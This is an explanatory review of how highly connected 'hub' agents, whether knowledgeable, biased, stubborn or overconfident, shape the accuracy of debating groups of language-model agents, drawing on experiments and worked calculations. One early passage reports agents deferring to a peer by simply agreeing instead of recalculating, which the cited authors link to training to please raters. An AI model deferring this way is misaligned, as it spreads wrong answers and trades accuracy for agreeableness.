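# How biased or knowledgeable hub agents affect the accuracy of groups of language models

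## Hubs, networks and group answers

A language-model agent is a running instance of a language model that has its own prompt and memory and exchanges messages with other agents. Developers give several agents the same question in the hope that the group will answer better than one agent would. In many of these groups, a few agents, called hubs, exchange messages with far more agents than the rest do. The agents with few connections make up the periphery. A hub's answer reaches many other agents early, so the group's accuracy may depend heavily on how knowledgeable the hub is, whether it is biased towards a wrong answer, and whether it is overconfident.

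The problem now also occurs outside the laboratory. Agents shop, search and post on people's behalf and encounter other agents while doing so (*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, 2026). The network around an agent determines what information it sees.

### How agents debate

Most of the relevant experiments use some form of multi-agent debate. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the basic procedure. Each agent answers the question alone, then receives the other agents' answers and reasoning and answers again. This exchange repeats for a few rounds.

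Du and colleagues give the example of counting the gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent made an algebra mistake and answered 225. The other correctly calculated 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. After reading this, the first agent corrected its count of the rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. A round later it wrote that it agreed with the other agent and gave 595. The debate produced the right answer, but the first agent's last step was to agree rather than recalculate, which would have spread a wrong answer just as well. Du and colleagues remarked that their agents were rather "agreeable", perhaps because developers train models to follow instructions and please human raters.

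In that procedure every agent reads every other. Regan, Gournail and Oka (2024), in *Problem-Solving in Language Model Networks*, let each agent read only its neighbours. From the second round on, the prompt contains the agent's own previous response and its neighbours' responses, and asks for the answer again. After the last round the most common answer becomes the group's. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, give the general form. If x is the question and N(i) is the set of agents whose answers agent i can see (its own included), then its answer in round t is

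y_i(t) = D(x; the answers y_j(t−1) of all j in N(i)),

where D stands for one round of reading and answering again. A vote over the answers of round T yields the result. With T = 0 nobody reads anybody, and what remains is a plain vote.

### Networks and their shapes

In a network of agents, each agent is a node, and a link between two nodes is a channel for messages. A link can be directed, so that messages travel only one way. The degree of a node is the number of its links, as Newman defines it in the glossary of *The structure and function of complex networks*. Degree centrality ranks nodes by degree, often after dividing by the highest possible degree, which is n − 1 in a network of n nodes.

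In a network of seven agents, A to G, A is linked to B, C, D, E and F, and F is also linked to G. A is the hub, with degree 5 and degree centrality 5/6; F has degree 2 and the others have degree 1. If only G knows the correct answer, F can read it in round two, A in round three, and B, C, D and E in round four, provided that F and then A adopt it. A's own first answer reaches its five neighbours in round two. B, C, D and E therefore see the hub's answer two rounds before they can see G's, which can reach them only through the hub.

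Five network shapes recur in the literature. In a star, one agent is linked to all the others, which are not linked to each other, so with seven agents the centre has degree 6 and the rest have degree 1. In a ring, each agent has two neighbours. In a complete network, every agent reads every other agent, which takes n(n − 1)/2 links, or 21 for seven agents and 300 for twenty-five. The amount of reading this requires is one reason to look for sparser shapes. With 25 agents, Regan and colleagues counted about 125,000 input tokens (the word fragments that models process) per round in the complete network, compared with 28,600 in random ones.

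A random network links each pair of agents with the same fixed probability. Degrees then cluster around the average, and in large random networks highly connected nodes are practically absent. A scale-free network has many nodes of low degree and a few of very high degree, with the share of nodes with degree k falling off as a power of k. Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, explained how that pattern can arise. The network grows node by node, and each new node links to an existing node with a probability proportional to the links that node already has. If an eighth agent with a single link joined the seven above under this rule, it would pick A with probability 5/12 and G with probability 1/12. Nodes that gain links early therefore tend to gain more, and some become hubs. A network of 25 agents is too small to verify a power law, so "scale-free" here describes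 how the network is built, but the method does produce hubs.

Newman's review also describes how researchers deleted nodes from a map of the Internet. Deleting nodes at random hardly changed the distances between the remaining ones, whereas deleting a few per cent of the best-connected nodes cut off nearly all communication. A hub agent that is wrong differs from a deleted node because it stays in the network and keeps sending messages.

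### Hubs that persuade and hubs that decide

Experiments that use the word "hub" can differ in an important way, which is who gives the final answer. A participating hub joins the discussion, but a vote or consensus decides the answer, so the hub can only persuade. In one experiment, Regan and colleagues planted right or wrong answers in hubs and excluded those hubs from the vote, so any effect had to pass through other agents.

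A deciding hub reads the other agents' reports, and its own answer counts as the group's. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a star network with such a hub. Six peripheral agents judged whether a claim was true, and each sent the hub its verdict, its confidence and a short justification. Messages ran only towards the hub, so it set the group's answer without influencing the other agents.

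Suppose five of the six peripheral agents call a claim true, while the sixth and the hub call it false. If all seven vote, "true" wins five to two. If the hub decides, the group's answer is "false" unless the five reports change the hub's verdict.

### Knowledgeable, biased, stubborn, miscalibrated

These four words describe different properties, and one hub can have several of them. The examples for all four use a true claim from the test set of Han and colleagues, that flushing a toilet with the lid open can release pathogens into the air. Hub A judges this claim, and the figures for A are invented.

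Agent A is knowledgeable if it is more likely than the other agents to be right on this question. For example, it might judge 90 in 100 such health claims correctly while the others judge 70 correctly, though it could still be wrong about this one.

A is biased if its errors lean in one direction. If it dismisses alarming health claims too readily, for example, it will tend to call this one false. On a claim that is false, the same bias would make it look like an expert. Some experimenters use "biased" more loosely, for a hub they have given a fixed answer, which is why Regan and colleagues speak of "correctly biased" hubs.

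A is stubborn if it keeps its answer whatever it reads. For example, five neighbours explain how droplets rise from the bowl, and A still answers "false". If A had started with "true", the same stubbornness would have stopped mistaken neighbours from changing its right answer. A planted hub that never changes its wrong answer is both wrong and stubborn, so researchers who test only such hubs cannot tell how much of the damage comes from the stubbornness.

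A is miscalibrated if its stated confidence does not match how often it is right. For example, it might report 95% confidence on claims like this one but be right on only 70% of them.

Miscalibration does harm when confidence acts as a weight. Han and colleagues pool verdicts by a rule of this kind. Write y = 1 for "false" and y = 0 for "true", let p be an agent's stated confidence, and let α be the weight that the hub puts on itself. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the pooled score is

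s = [α·p·y + (1 − α)·Σ p_j·y_j] / [α·p + (1 − α)·Σ p_j],

where the sums run over the agents that report to the hub, and the group's verdict is "false" if s is at least 0.5. Go back to the split above, with five reports of "true" and one of "false", each at a confidence of 0.6, and set α to 0.75, the value that most often did best in their tests. If A says "false" with confidence 0.95, the score is 0.53 and the group is wrong. If A gives 0.70, which is its real hit rate, the score is 0.47 and the group is right. The verdict flips at a stated confidence of 0.8. A knows exactly as much in both cases.

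Han and colleagues warn that the confidence their agents report may partly reflect an assertive style. Calibrating reported confidence seems to help a little. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a comparison in which a vote weighted by calibrated confidence did slightly better than a plain vote or one weighted by raw confidence.

### Measuring the group against a fair baseline

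Collective accuracy is the share of questions on which the group's final answer is correct, not the share of agents who are right. Under plurality voting, a group can be right even when most of its agents are wrong. For example, if 25 agents answer a four-option question, ten votes for the correct option win when the other fifteen split eight to seven between two wrong options. When a hub decides the answer, collective accuracy is the hub's accuracy after it has read the reports.

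The figure needs two comparisons. A single agent shows whether assembling a group was worthwhile at all. A vote among agents that do not talk shows whether the talking added anything, because voting alone can raise accuracy a good deal: if seven agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 87% of the time. (Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is usually smaller.)

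Early results favoured debate over both a single agent and a vote. In arithmetic tests with three agents running on the 2023 version of ChatGPT, Du and colleagues reported 67% accuracy for a single agent, 69% for a vote and 82% for debate. Choi and colleagues later compared the methods on seven benchmarks, using five agents and two small models. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% with a single agent, 73.8% with the best form of debate and 76.9% with a vote without debate. The averages for Llama3.1-8B, in the same order, were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The variant in which a central agent wrote the updated answer from the others' responses averaged below the single agent with both models, although the arithmetic test accounts for most of the shortfall with Qwen. Comparing forms of debate only with each other would not have revealed this shortfall.

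Choi and colleagues also offer an explanation, based on a model in which each agent adds the answers it reads to a running tally. In this model, an agent's expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round, so discussion changes agents' beliefs without bringing them closer to the truth on average. But the model assumes that all agents start with identical beliefs, so it does not cover a hub that knows more than its neighbours.

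Debate also uses more computation than a single round of voting, since three agents over three rounds produce nine answers. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, therefore gave the vote nine answers too. Across 23 small open models and four automatically scored tasks, one agent averaged 80.4%, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%, and debate used 3.4 times as many tokens. They chose small models because the strongest ones make almost no errors on such tests, so the result may not carry over to harder problems and better models. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), however, puts debate slightly ahead of voting on average, with many wins and losses that cancel out.

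A fair comparison also requires giving the single agent an adequate budget. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that one agent with ten times the usual output allowance, and a prompt to check its work, matched or beat debate while using far fewer tokens. A Qwen model scored 66.7% on hard general-knowledge questions using 619 tokens, while debate scored 60.7% using 17,401. However, the prompts differed in wording, and on one set of hard maths problems the instruction to check its work made another model perform worse than its ordinary single-agent baseline.

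A group with a hub should also be compared with the hub alone. If hub A is right 90% of the time on its own, its neighbours 70% and the group 85%, the group is more accurate than most of its members, but asking only A would still have been better.

### Three views of what to do with a hub

Regan and colleagues propose putting large models at the hubs and smaller ones at the periphery, because a well-placed agent that knows the answer can spread it. Another view is that influence should be spread evenly. This view draws on classical models in which people repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions, and a large group converges on the truth only if no single member stays too influential. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) summarise these models in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, but they argue that one must look at how agents weigh what they read, because a link shows only what an agent could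 take in. In their view, a group may follow a few prominent sources or pool what all its members know, depending on how narrowly its agents attend.

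## An experiment with planted right and wrong hubs

The proposal to put large models at the hubs grew out of a 2024 experiment in which all the agents ran on the same modest model. Regan and colleagues fixed the answers of two agents in a group of 25, placed them either at the hubs or at the periphery, and counted how often the remaining agents voted for the correct option. Newer models have long since surpassed the one they used, but the design is still useful because the experimenters controlled the two agents' answers separately from their position in the network.

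### Design

All 25 agents ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. They answered 100 high-school mathematics questions from MMLU, a large collection of four-option multiple-choice exam questions. Each debate had four rounds, followed by a vote. Regan and colleagues built three scale-free networks and asked the agents the questions three times.

For the biased versions, the experimenters gave the two agents with the most connections an answer to every question, always correct in one version and always incorrect in the other. These planted hubs argued for that answer in every round. They had no vote, so the 23 ordinary agents decided the result. As a control, the experimenters repeated both versions with the two planted agents at the periphery. They also ran unbiased debates in random networks, complete networks, and groups whose agents had no links and reread only their own answers.

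| Network | Planted agents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | none | 64.8% |
| Scale-free | two right hubs | 88.1% |
| Scale-free | two wrong hubs | 43.8% |
| Scale-free | two right peripheral agents | 65.7% |
| Scale-free | two wrong peripheral agents | 64.9% |
| Random | none | 68.2% |
| Complete | none | 67.7% |
| Unconnected | none | 63.9% |

### The effect of position

Two hub agents defending right answers raised accuracy by 23.3 points over the unbiased scale-free network, and two defending wrong answers lowered it by 21.0. At the periphery, two planted agents changed accuracy by less than one point, and the pair defending wrong answers did no measurable harm. Since the number of planted agents and the kinds of answers they defended were the same in both places, the difference must come from their position. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*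 (2026) reports a similar effect of position in a later experiment, where agents had to settle on a shared convention and no answer was correct. The share of agents needed to overturn an established convention was smallest when they were at the hubs and largest when they were at nodes of low degree.

These agents adopted a hub's correct answer more readily than an incorrect one, perhaps because they could sometimes see the flaw in the argument for the wrong option. The two shifts in accuracy were almost equal, but right hubs had fewer answers to change. The unbiased group was wrong on 35.2% of the questions, and right hubs removed about two thirds of those errors. Wrong hubs removed about one third of the group's correct answers, which made up the other 64.8%. (Both fractions are net, since some questions may have moved the other way.) Even so, two wrong hubs among the 25 agents were enough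 to bring the group's accuracy below half.

The differences between the unbiased networks are much smaller and deserve less weight. Random networks beat scale-free ones by 3.4 points. Regan and colleagues report error margins of about one point, but with only 100 questions, a score near 65% has a standard error of nearly five points as an estimate of accuracy on similar questions. Comparing two networks on the same questions is less noisy, but the choice of questions could still explain much of the gap.

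The random networks also seem to have had more links than the scale-free ones. They used 28,600 input tokens per round, compared with 21,800 for the scale-free networks and 5,000 for an unconnected group, in which each agent rereads a single response. If responses were of similar length, an agent had about 4.7 neighbours on average in a random network and 3.4 in a scale-free one. The hubs may therefore not be the only reason the scale-free groups did slightly worse.

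The unconnected groups scored lowest, but only 0.9 points below the unbiased scale-free ones. Their agents kept switching between right and wrong answers, whereas in the connected groups more and more agents settled on the right one. Regan and colleagues took this as a sign that collaboration matters, though the success of self-checking in *The Cost of Consensus* weakens that interpretation.

### How the answers changed from round to round

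Accuracy was about 50% in the first round, before agents had read each other's answers. With right hubs, it rose to about 80% in round two, when agents first read the hubs' answers, and then more slowly to a final 88.1%. Many agents switched from a wrong answer to the right one in round two, and those that already had the right answer tended to keep it.

With wrong hubs, accuracy also rose in round two. It then fell as a growing number of agents switched from correct answers to incorrect ones. It ended below its starting level, so the agents would have done better without reading each other's answers.

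The early rise is odd because the hubs' neighbours first read the wrong answer in round two. A second attempt may help regardless of what an agent reads. In *The Cost of Consensus*, every condition with several rounds clearly beat a single attempt, including one in which agents read reasoning copied from unrelated problems. The wrong answer also needs time to spread. In round two, it reaches only agents linked directly to a hub. From round three on, those who adopted it pass it to their own neighbours, and an agent may then see the same wrong option in several responses without being able to tell that they all trace back to one hub.

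This timing makes it hard to choose the number of rounds. Stopping after round two would have prevented most of the damage from wrong hubs, but the group with right hubs would have scored about eight points lower.

### What makes an agent change its answer

Regan and colleagues also looked at single agents. They estimated the probability

P(agent is right in round n | its own answer in round n − 1, number of its neighbours right in round n − 1).

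This probability rose with the number of correct neighbours. For a given number, it was higher if the agent had been right the round before, though the agent's previous answer mattered less as more of its neighbours were right. Having the right answer therefore gave an agent some protection against mistaken neighbours, but often not enough, as the switches in the wrong-hub networks show.

Part of this pattern would appear even if agents ignored each other, because questions differ in difficulty. On an easy question, an agent usually has correct neighbours and would usually be right without them. On a hard question, both are rare. Pooling easy and hard questions therefore makes correct neighbours look persuasive when they may only indicate that the question is easy. An agent's own previous answer can look influential for the same reason.

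The planted hubs do not have this problem, because the experimenters chose those agents' answers regardless of how difficult the question was. The gap between 88.1% and 43.8% therefore measures influence directly. It is the experiment's strongest evidence that agents follow what they read, even when they had already found the right answer.

### Agreement as a sign of doubt

A vote yields one answer per question and hides how close the result was. Regan and colleagues therefore measured agreement with the Simpson index, which ecologists use for the diversity of species. If p_i is the share of agents that give response i in the last round, the index is

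λ = Σ p_i².

The index is the chance that two randomly drawn agents gave the same response (the same agent may be drawn twice). It equals 1 if all agents agree and 0.5 if they split into two equal camps. The lowest possible value was 0.2 because the experiment allowed five responses (the four options and "undetermined" for an agent that named no valid option). If 23 voters split 18, 3, 1 and 1, the index is 0.63. If they split 13, 6, 3 and 1, it is 0.41, although the leading option still has a majority.

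| Network | All questions | Group right | Group wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free, unbiased | 0.623 | 0.712 | 0.459 |
| Scale-free, right hubs | 0.613 | 0.641 | 0.405 |
| Scale-free, wrong hubs | 0.506 | 0.633 | 0.407 |
| Complete | 0.710 | 0.775 | 0.574 |

In every network, agents agreed more on questions that the group got right. A divided vote is therefore a sign that the group's answer may be wrong, and it can be used when the correct answer isn't known.

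The overall index falls from 0.613 with right hubs to 0.506 with wrong ones because groups with wrong hubs are wrong more often, and groups that are wrong are more divided. The type of hub makes almost no difference to the index among questions the groups got right (0.641 with right hubs and 0.633 with wrong ones) or among those they got wrong (0.405 and 0.407). A low index is therefore a reason to doubt the answer, but it does not show that a hub is the cause.

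No single threshold would suit all networks. Complete networks averaged 0.574 when they were wrong, not far below the 0.633 that groups with wrong hubs reached when they were right. Agents in a complete network all read each other, so they converge more on both wrong and right answers.

The index also works less well if mistaken agents all choose the same wrong option, as language models often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong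 option 87% of the time. A group of such models can be nearly unanimous and still wrong, so the warning that worked for GPT-3.5-Turbo may fail for better models.

### How often a hub has to be right

The two planted extremes allow a rough estimate of how reliable hubs must be before they help. Regan and colleagues do not make this calculation; the arithmetic below only combines their figures. Suppose that the two hubs are right together with probability c and wrong together otherwise. The group's accuracy in per cent is then about

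88.1c + 43.8(1 − c) = 43.8 + 44.3c.

This must exceed 64.8% to beat the unbiased scale-free network, so c must exceed 21.0/44.3, or 0.47. To beat a random network, at 68.2%, c must exceed 24.4/44.3, or 0.55. The first threshold is low because the unbiased network's hubs are ordinary agents, and the planted pair only has to do better than they do. The second threshold is the relevant one for a developer who is free to choose the network, since they could use a random network of the same agents instead.

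Comparing the group with the hub alone adds an upper threshold. A hub that is right with probability c would score 100c% alone, which exceeds the group's 43.8 + 44.3c once c is above 0.79. At c = 0.9, for example, the hub alone would score 90% and the group about 84%. On these figures, a debate around strong hubs beats both alternatives only if the hubs are right between 55% and 79% of the time. A random network is more accurate below that range, and the hub alone is more accurate above it. Even with hubs that were always right, the group reached only 88.1%.

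These thresholds are rough, mainly because they come from a formula in which a hub's errors fall on questions at random. Real hubs err most on hard questions, where the other agents are also likely to be wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

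To see why this matters, let R be the group's accuracy on a particular question with right hubs, W its accuracy with wrong hubs, and D = R − W the difference that the hubs make there. If the hubs are right on that question with probability c, the group's expected accuracy is W + cD. Averaged over all questions, this becomes

mean(W) + mean(c) · mean(D) + cov(c, D).

The simple formula leaves out the last term, the covariance between how often the hubs are right on a question and how much the group depends on them for that question. If the hubs tend to be right on questions the group would get right without them, and wrong on questions where it depends on them, the covariance is negative and the group does worse than the formula predicts.

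In an invented example that shows the size of the effect, half the questions are easy and half are hard. The group scores 98% with right hubs and 65% with wrong ones on the easy questions, and 78.2% and 22.6% on the hard ones. These values average to the measured 88.1% and 43.8%. If the hubs are right 60% of the time on both kinds of question, the group scores 70.4%. If they are right on 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones, their overall accuracy is still 60%, but the group scores only 67.0%. That is below the 68.2% of a random network, even though the simple formula put these hubs above the threshold.

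The correction could also go the other way. On very hard questions, the group may be wrong even without a wrong hub, in which case a wrong hub would do most of its harm on easier questions. Regan and colleagues have published their networks and the agents' responses from every round, so researchers could calculate the difference between right and wrong hubs for each question.

The two planted hubs were also always both right or both wrong, so the experiment did not measure what happens when hubs contradict each other. Two real hubs would sometimes disagree, and their neighbours would then have to choose between them. Hubs running on the same model would probably disagree less often than hubs running on different models, and so be more like the planted pairs.

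### What planted answers leave open

Unlike the stubborn planted hubs, ordinary hubs may change their answers after reading their neighbours, so a mistaken hub may drop its error and a correct one may be persuaded to abandon its answer. Either change would make the gap between the results smaller than the one between 88.1% and 43.8%.

The model's age also limits the result. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) places models from several years on one scale of mathematical ability, on which higher values are better. GPT-3.5-Turbo scores −2.52, compared with −2.00 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, and 1.64 for Kimi K2 Thinking, from late 2025. Strong current models would solve nearly all of these high-school questions alone, so a right hub would have almost nothing to add. A new version of the experiment would therefore need harder questions. It would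 also need another model, since OpenAI's *Deprecations* set October 23, 2026 as the date for removing GPT-3.5-Turbo from its standard service for developers. The experiment cannot show whether newer agents are better at resisting or correcting a wrong hub.

The most important gap is that the experiment did not test the proposal to put larger models at the hubs, which might raise accuracy without running a large model for every agent. The right hubs ran on the same model as the other agents and knew no more mathematics, but the experimenters had told them the answer. A more capable model would be right more often than its neighbours, but not always, and it might argue for a wrong option more convincingly than GPT-3.5-Turbo could. Smaller models might also fail to follow its reasoning when it is right. The 88.1% figure therefore shows how far correct answers can spread from two hubs that always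 have them, but provides little evidence of how often a capable model would have them. Regan and colleagues left the test with stronger models at the centre to later research, and others, including Liu and colleagues, have since varied which agents occupy the central positions.

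## The case for putting the most capable agent at the centre

Unlike the hubs planted with correct answers, a capable model at the centre would have to find the correct answers itself before it could spread them. The argument for putting it there has four premises. Agents differ in competence, so their answers should be weighted differently. A central agent reaches the others in few steps. One expensive model at the centre costs less than an expensive model at every node. Agents often adopt a better answer when they read it along with its reasoning.

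The argument is strongest when the information is scattered across the group, so that no agent could answer alone.

### Uneven competence and uneven influence

Suppose the agents estimate a number, and their errors are independent and average zero. The most precise weighted average then weights each agent in proportion to 1/s_i², where s_i² is the variance of agent i's error. Liu and colleagues prove that their model of agent networks can reach this optimum when agents differ in precision.

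In a hypothetical group of 25 agents, one has a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 unit and the other 24 have typical errors of 5. If the strong agent answers alone, the typical error is therefore 1. Counting all 25 equally only lowers it to 0.98, but the best weights, which give the strong agent 51% of the influence and each of the others 2%, lower it to 0.71.

The strong agent's best share of influence depends on how much more competent it is than the others. If the other agents' typical error were only 2 units, its share should be 14%. A central position does not guarantee either share, and agents running on the same model rarely make independent errors. The calculation supports giving better agents more influence, but not as much as possible.

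### Why symmetric debate adds nothing on average

Another argument for putting the most capable agent at the centre starts from the running-tally model of Choi and colleagues. In that model, an agent's belief in an option is the option's share of the agent's tally, and the agent chooses its answer at random, weighted by its beliefs.

Let p be an agent's belief in the correct answer, A the size of its tally, m the number of answers it reads, and q its neighbours' average belief in the correct answer. Its expected belief after reading is

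(A·p + m·q)/(A + m) = p + [m/(A + m)]·(q − p).

If q equals p, the expected belief does not change. For example, an agent with 6 of its 10 tally marks on the correct answer has p = 0.6. If it reads one answer from each of five neighbours with the same belief, it can expect three to be correct, which makes 9 marks out of 15, or 0.6 again. A process like this, whose expected next value equals its current value, is called a martingale.

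The theorem covers only the case where q equals p, but the same updating rule also applies when one neighbour is a knowledgeable hub. If one of the five neighbours is a hub with a belief of 0.95, q rises to 0.67 and the agent's expected belief rises to 0.62. However, if the hub has a tally of 10 and reads five neighbours at 0.6, its own belief falls from 0.95 to an expected 0.83. In this model, a capable hub should therefore send more than it reads, or give its own answer more weight than its neighbours' answers.

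Groups can also gain accuracy without a difference in knowledge between agents. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that the expected belief in the correct answer rises if agents weight answers by confidence and confidence tends to be higher for correct answers. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), the gain comes from training agents to criticise what they read, provided that their criticism favours the truth on average. Both methods can work without a hub because they treat right and wrong answers differently.

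Some models may do this without special training. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate gained little over a vote with Qwen2.5-3B agents but showed a lasting gain with Qwen3-4B agents under the same procedure. The martingale argument is therefore a reason to look for some asymmetry, and a strong hub is only one candidate.

### Strong agents in a colouring task

Liu and colleagues directly tested placement on AgentsNet, a set of coordination tasks for networks of agents. Each agent had to choose a colour that none of its neighbours had chosen. A conflict is a link between two agents with the same colour. The number of colours was one more than the largest number of neighbours any agent had, so a solution without conflicts always existed.

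Two agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B and the rest on the weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B. The experimenters put the two strong agents at either the best-connected or the least-connected nodes, so only their position differed. The networks grew by Barabási and Albert's rule, with each new agent linking to two existing ones. After four rounds, groups of 8 had 1.5 fewer conflicts with the strong agents at the centre than at the periphery, and groups of 50 had 10.6 fewer.

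| Network | Strong agents | Conflicts, central | Conflicts, peripheral | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 agents, with hubs | 2 | 9.3 | 15.1 | 5.8 |
| 32 agents, with hubs | 1 | 17.2 | 23.3 | 6.1 |
| 16 agents, small-world | 2 | 13.9 | 16.1 | 2.2 |
| 32 agents, small-world | 2 | 33.0 | 30.1 | −2.9 |

The growth from 1.5 to 10.6 avoided conflicts partly reflects the size of the networks, since under this rule 8 agents have about 12 links and 50 agents have about 96. Central placement avoided roughly one conflict for every eight links in the small network and every nine in the large one. The rate fell only slightly even though the two strong agents made up a quarter of the small group and only 4% of the large one.

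In the small-world networks, where most agents have about four neighbours and none is a large hub, the advantage shrank with 16 agents and reversed with 32. This fits the idea that the benefit depends on how many links a strong agent has, though Liu and colleagues call the reversal only suggestive because they did not record the results of the separate runs.

A strong hub could produce these results without improving any other agent's choice. An agent that avoids its neighbours' colours removes the conflicts on its own links, and a hub has more links. The weak agents also did badly. A network of 16 agents with 28 links has at least five colours to choose from, so random choices would leave at most 5.6 conflicts on average, fewer than either placement left. One likely reason is that agents running on the same model, with its randomness switched off, kept switching to the same colour at the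 same time. If so, a hub running on a different model would help partly because it behaves differently. Counting the conflicts between weak agents separately would show whether the hubs influenced other agents.

The advantage also did not appear consistently in a coding task in which agents completed largely separate parts. The completion score was 0.61 higher with a strong agent at the hub than with one at the edge in one run, but 0.58 lower in another.

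### A task without a tempting wrong answer

The main objection to the colouring test is that no single wrong colour attracts the whole group. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it useful because it separates the effect of placement from herding. It also means the test measures coordination, not whether a capable hub resists a plausible error or talks its neighbours out of one. The experiments with deliberately wrong hubs had already shown that an agent in a central position can spread errors too.

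Varying the size of the central model on questions with a tempting wrong answer would address the objection. Liu and colleagues list such a test in their experimental set-up, with central agents from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and a second series with Llama models. However, the size comparison in their appendix varies the other agents, the followers, and keeps a leader with a fixed wrong answer at the centre. When the followers attended almost only to the leader, the group's estimation error was 57.6 with 0.5-billion-parameter followers, 14.3 with 1.5 billion, 41.5 with 3 billion and 46.5 with 7 billion. Larger followers did not reliably reduce the error under a wrong leader, and the comparison does not test whether a larger leader would be right more often.

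### Ability and documents in a network of 100

*Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang, 2025) comes closer to answering the objection. In its experiments, 100 agents chose between a correct answer, a plausible wrong one and "don't know". In the standard version, all of them ran on Llama-3.1-8B and exchanged answers for ten rounds. Only 35% were guaranteed a passage containing the right answer. The others received a random passage, which could be correct, wrong, incomplete or empty.

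The questions came from books, recent news and Wikipedia facts that had changed after the model's training data ended. For the changed facts, the model's training could bias the agents towards the outdated answer.

Links in this experiment were directed, so a hub is an agent whose answers many others read. The number of readers per agent followed a power law with exponent 2.7. Under that distribution, nearly four in five agents have just one reader, and the most widely read agent typically has about ten.

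Jain and colleagues ran an experiment that mixed models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and varied which had more connections. On all three kinds of question, more agents ended with the right answer when the stronger model was better connected. This is the most direct support for putting the most capable agent at the centre, because the experiment varied both ability and position and agents could choose a wrong answer. But the paper plots the results as curves without stating an effect size, and the experiment covered only two small models.

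The outcome was also the share of agents who were right, not the accuracy of a group answer. A rise in that share from 55% to 65% on a question would not change the result of a majority vote, but a rise from 45% to 55% could.

Another experiment varied which agents received the correct passages. On the book questions, giving them to influential agents raised the share of correct answers in chains, trees and power-law networks, while giving them to less influential agents made little difference. This supports the premise that central agents reach the others more easily. It resembles the result with planted hubs, except that the agents here had to find the answer in a document.

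When the experimenters assigned passages at random, results varied more in the power-law network than in the chain or the tree. One plausible reason is that the outcome depended on which passages the hubs got. A developer who builds a network with hubs without knowing in advance which agent is well informed risks putting a poorly informed agent at a hub.

Strong agents can also help without being at the centre. When Jain and colleagues replaced a random 20% of the agents with GPT-4.1-mini, a stronger commercial model, the share of correct agents rose. A fair test of placement must therefore keep the number of strong agents constant, as the AgentsNet test did.

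The evidence for choosing a hub-heavy network at all is weaker. Jain and colleagues conclude that power-law networks spread correct information better than random ones, but they also found more extreme outcomes as the exponent of the power law increased. A higher exponent makes large hubs rarer and also reduces the total number of links, so the comparison does not show that adding hubs would help if the number of links stayed the same.

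### Does showing the reasoning help?

In Jain and colleagues' experiments, longer messages raised the share of agents that ended up correct. On the book questions, the share was 53.7% when agents exchanged only their answers, 63.1% with messages of up to 50 tokens, and 69.7% with up to 100. The corresponding shares were 58.9%, 62.3% and 65.6% for news, and 45.8%, 51.0% and 53.9% for changed facts.

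These averages support the premise that agents often adopt a better answer when they see the reasons for it, though the wide spread around them is a reason for caution. With bare answers, the standard deviation was about 41 percentage points on all three kinds of question, which suggests that many groups ended up either mostly right or mostly wrong. No agent ended on "don't know" with bare answers, compared with about 10% to 16% when messages were longer. Longer messages may therefore have helped partly by letting agents say they didn't know the answer.

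The explanations could also include facts from a document the reader had never seen. A stronger model's proof is harder to follow, because the reader has to check steps it might not have been able to produce itself. The result is better evidence for a central agent with more information than for one with more ability.

### A leader that asks for help

If a large model costs ten times as much per token as a small one and all agents write equally long messages, a round with 25 large agents costs 250 units, while a round with one large agent and 24 small ones costs 34. The large agent alone costs only 10, so the 24 small agents must contribute something to justify their cost.

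Each message an agent reads adds to the cost of running the group. If 25 agents debate for three rounds and each reads every other agent's messages, they read 1,800 messages. If a central agent instead exchanges messages with one other agent per round, the total is six.

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) built such a design in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, with one leader and several supporters. The leader first answers alone, and the process ends there if the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer suggest high confidence. Otherwise, a critic criticises the solution and the leader revises it. If the leader's confidence is still low, a second supporter gives hints, and after another revision an "expert" may do the same. Supporters are not allowed to state an answer, so the leader is a deciding hub.

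The table compares this design with a single agent, a vote among seven independent answers, and an all-to-all debate among three agents that ends in a vote. It shows accuracy on mathematics problems, with average tokens per question in brackets.

| Model and problems | One agent | Vote | Debate | Leader and supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, MATH-500 | 80.0% (700) | 86.4% (5,200) | 74.8% (11,800) | 87.2% (1,100) |
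| Gemini-2.0-Flash, hardest level | 55.7% (1,000) | 56.7% (7,400) | 56.0% (20,300) | 57.1% (1,800) |
| GPT-4.1-mini, MATH-500 | 73.0% (1,000) | 73.8% (7,300) | 73.8% (16,100) | 74.2% (1,800) |
| GPT-4.1-mini, hardest level | 79.8% (1,600) | 84.7% (11,700) | 86.4% (29,100) | 86.6% (2,600) |

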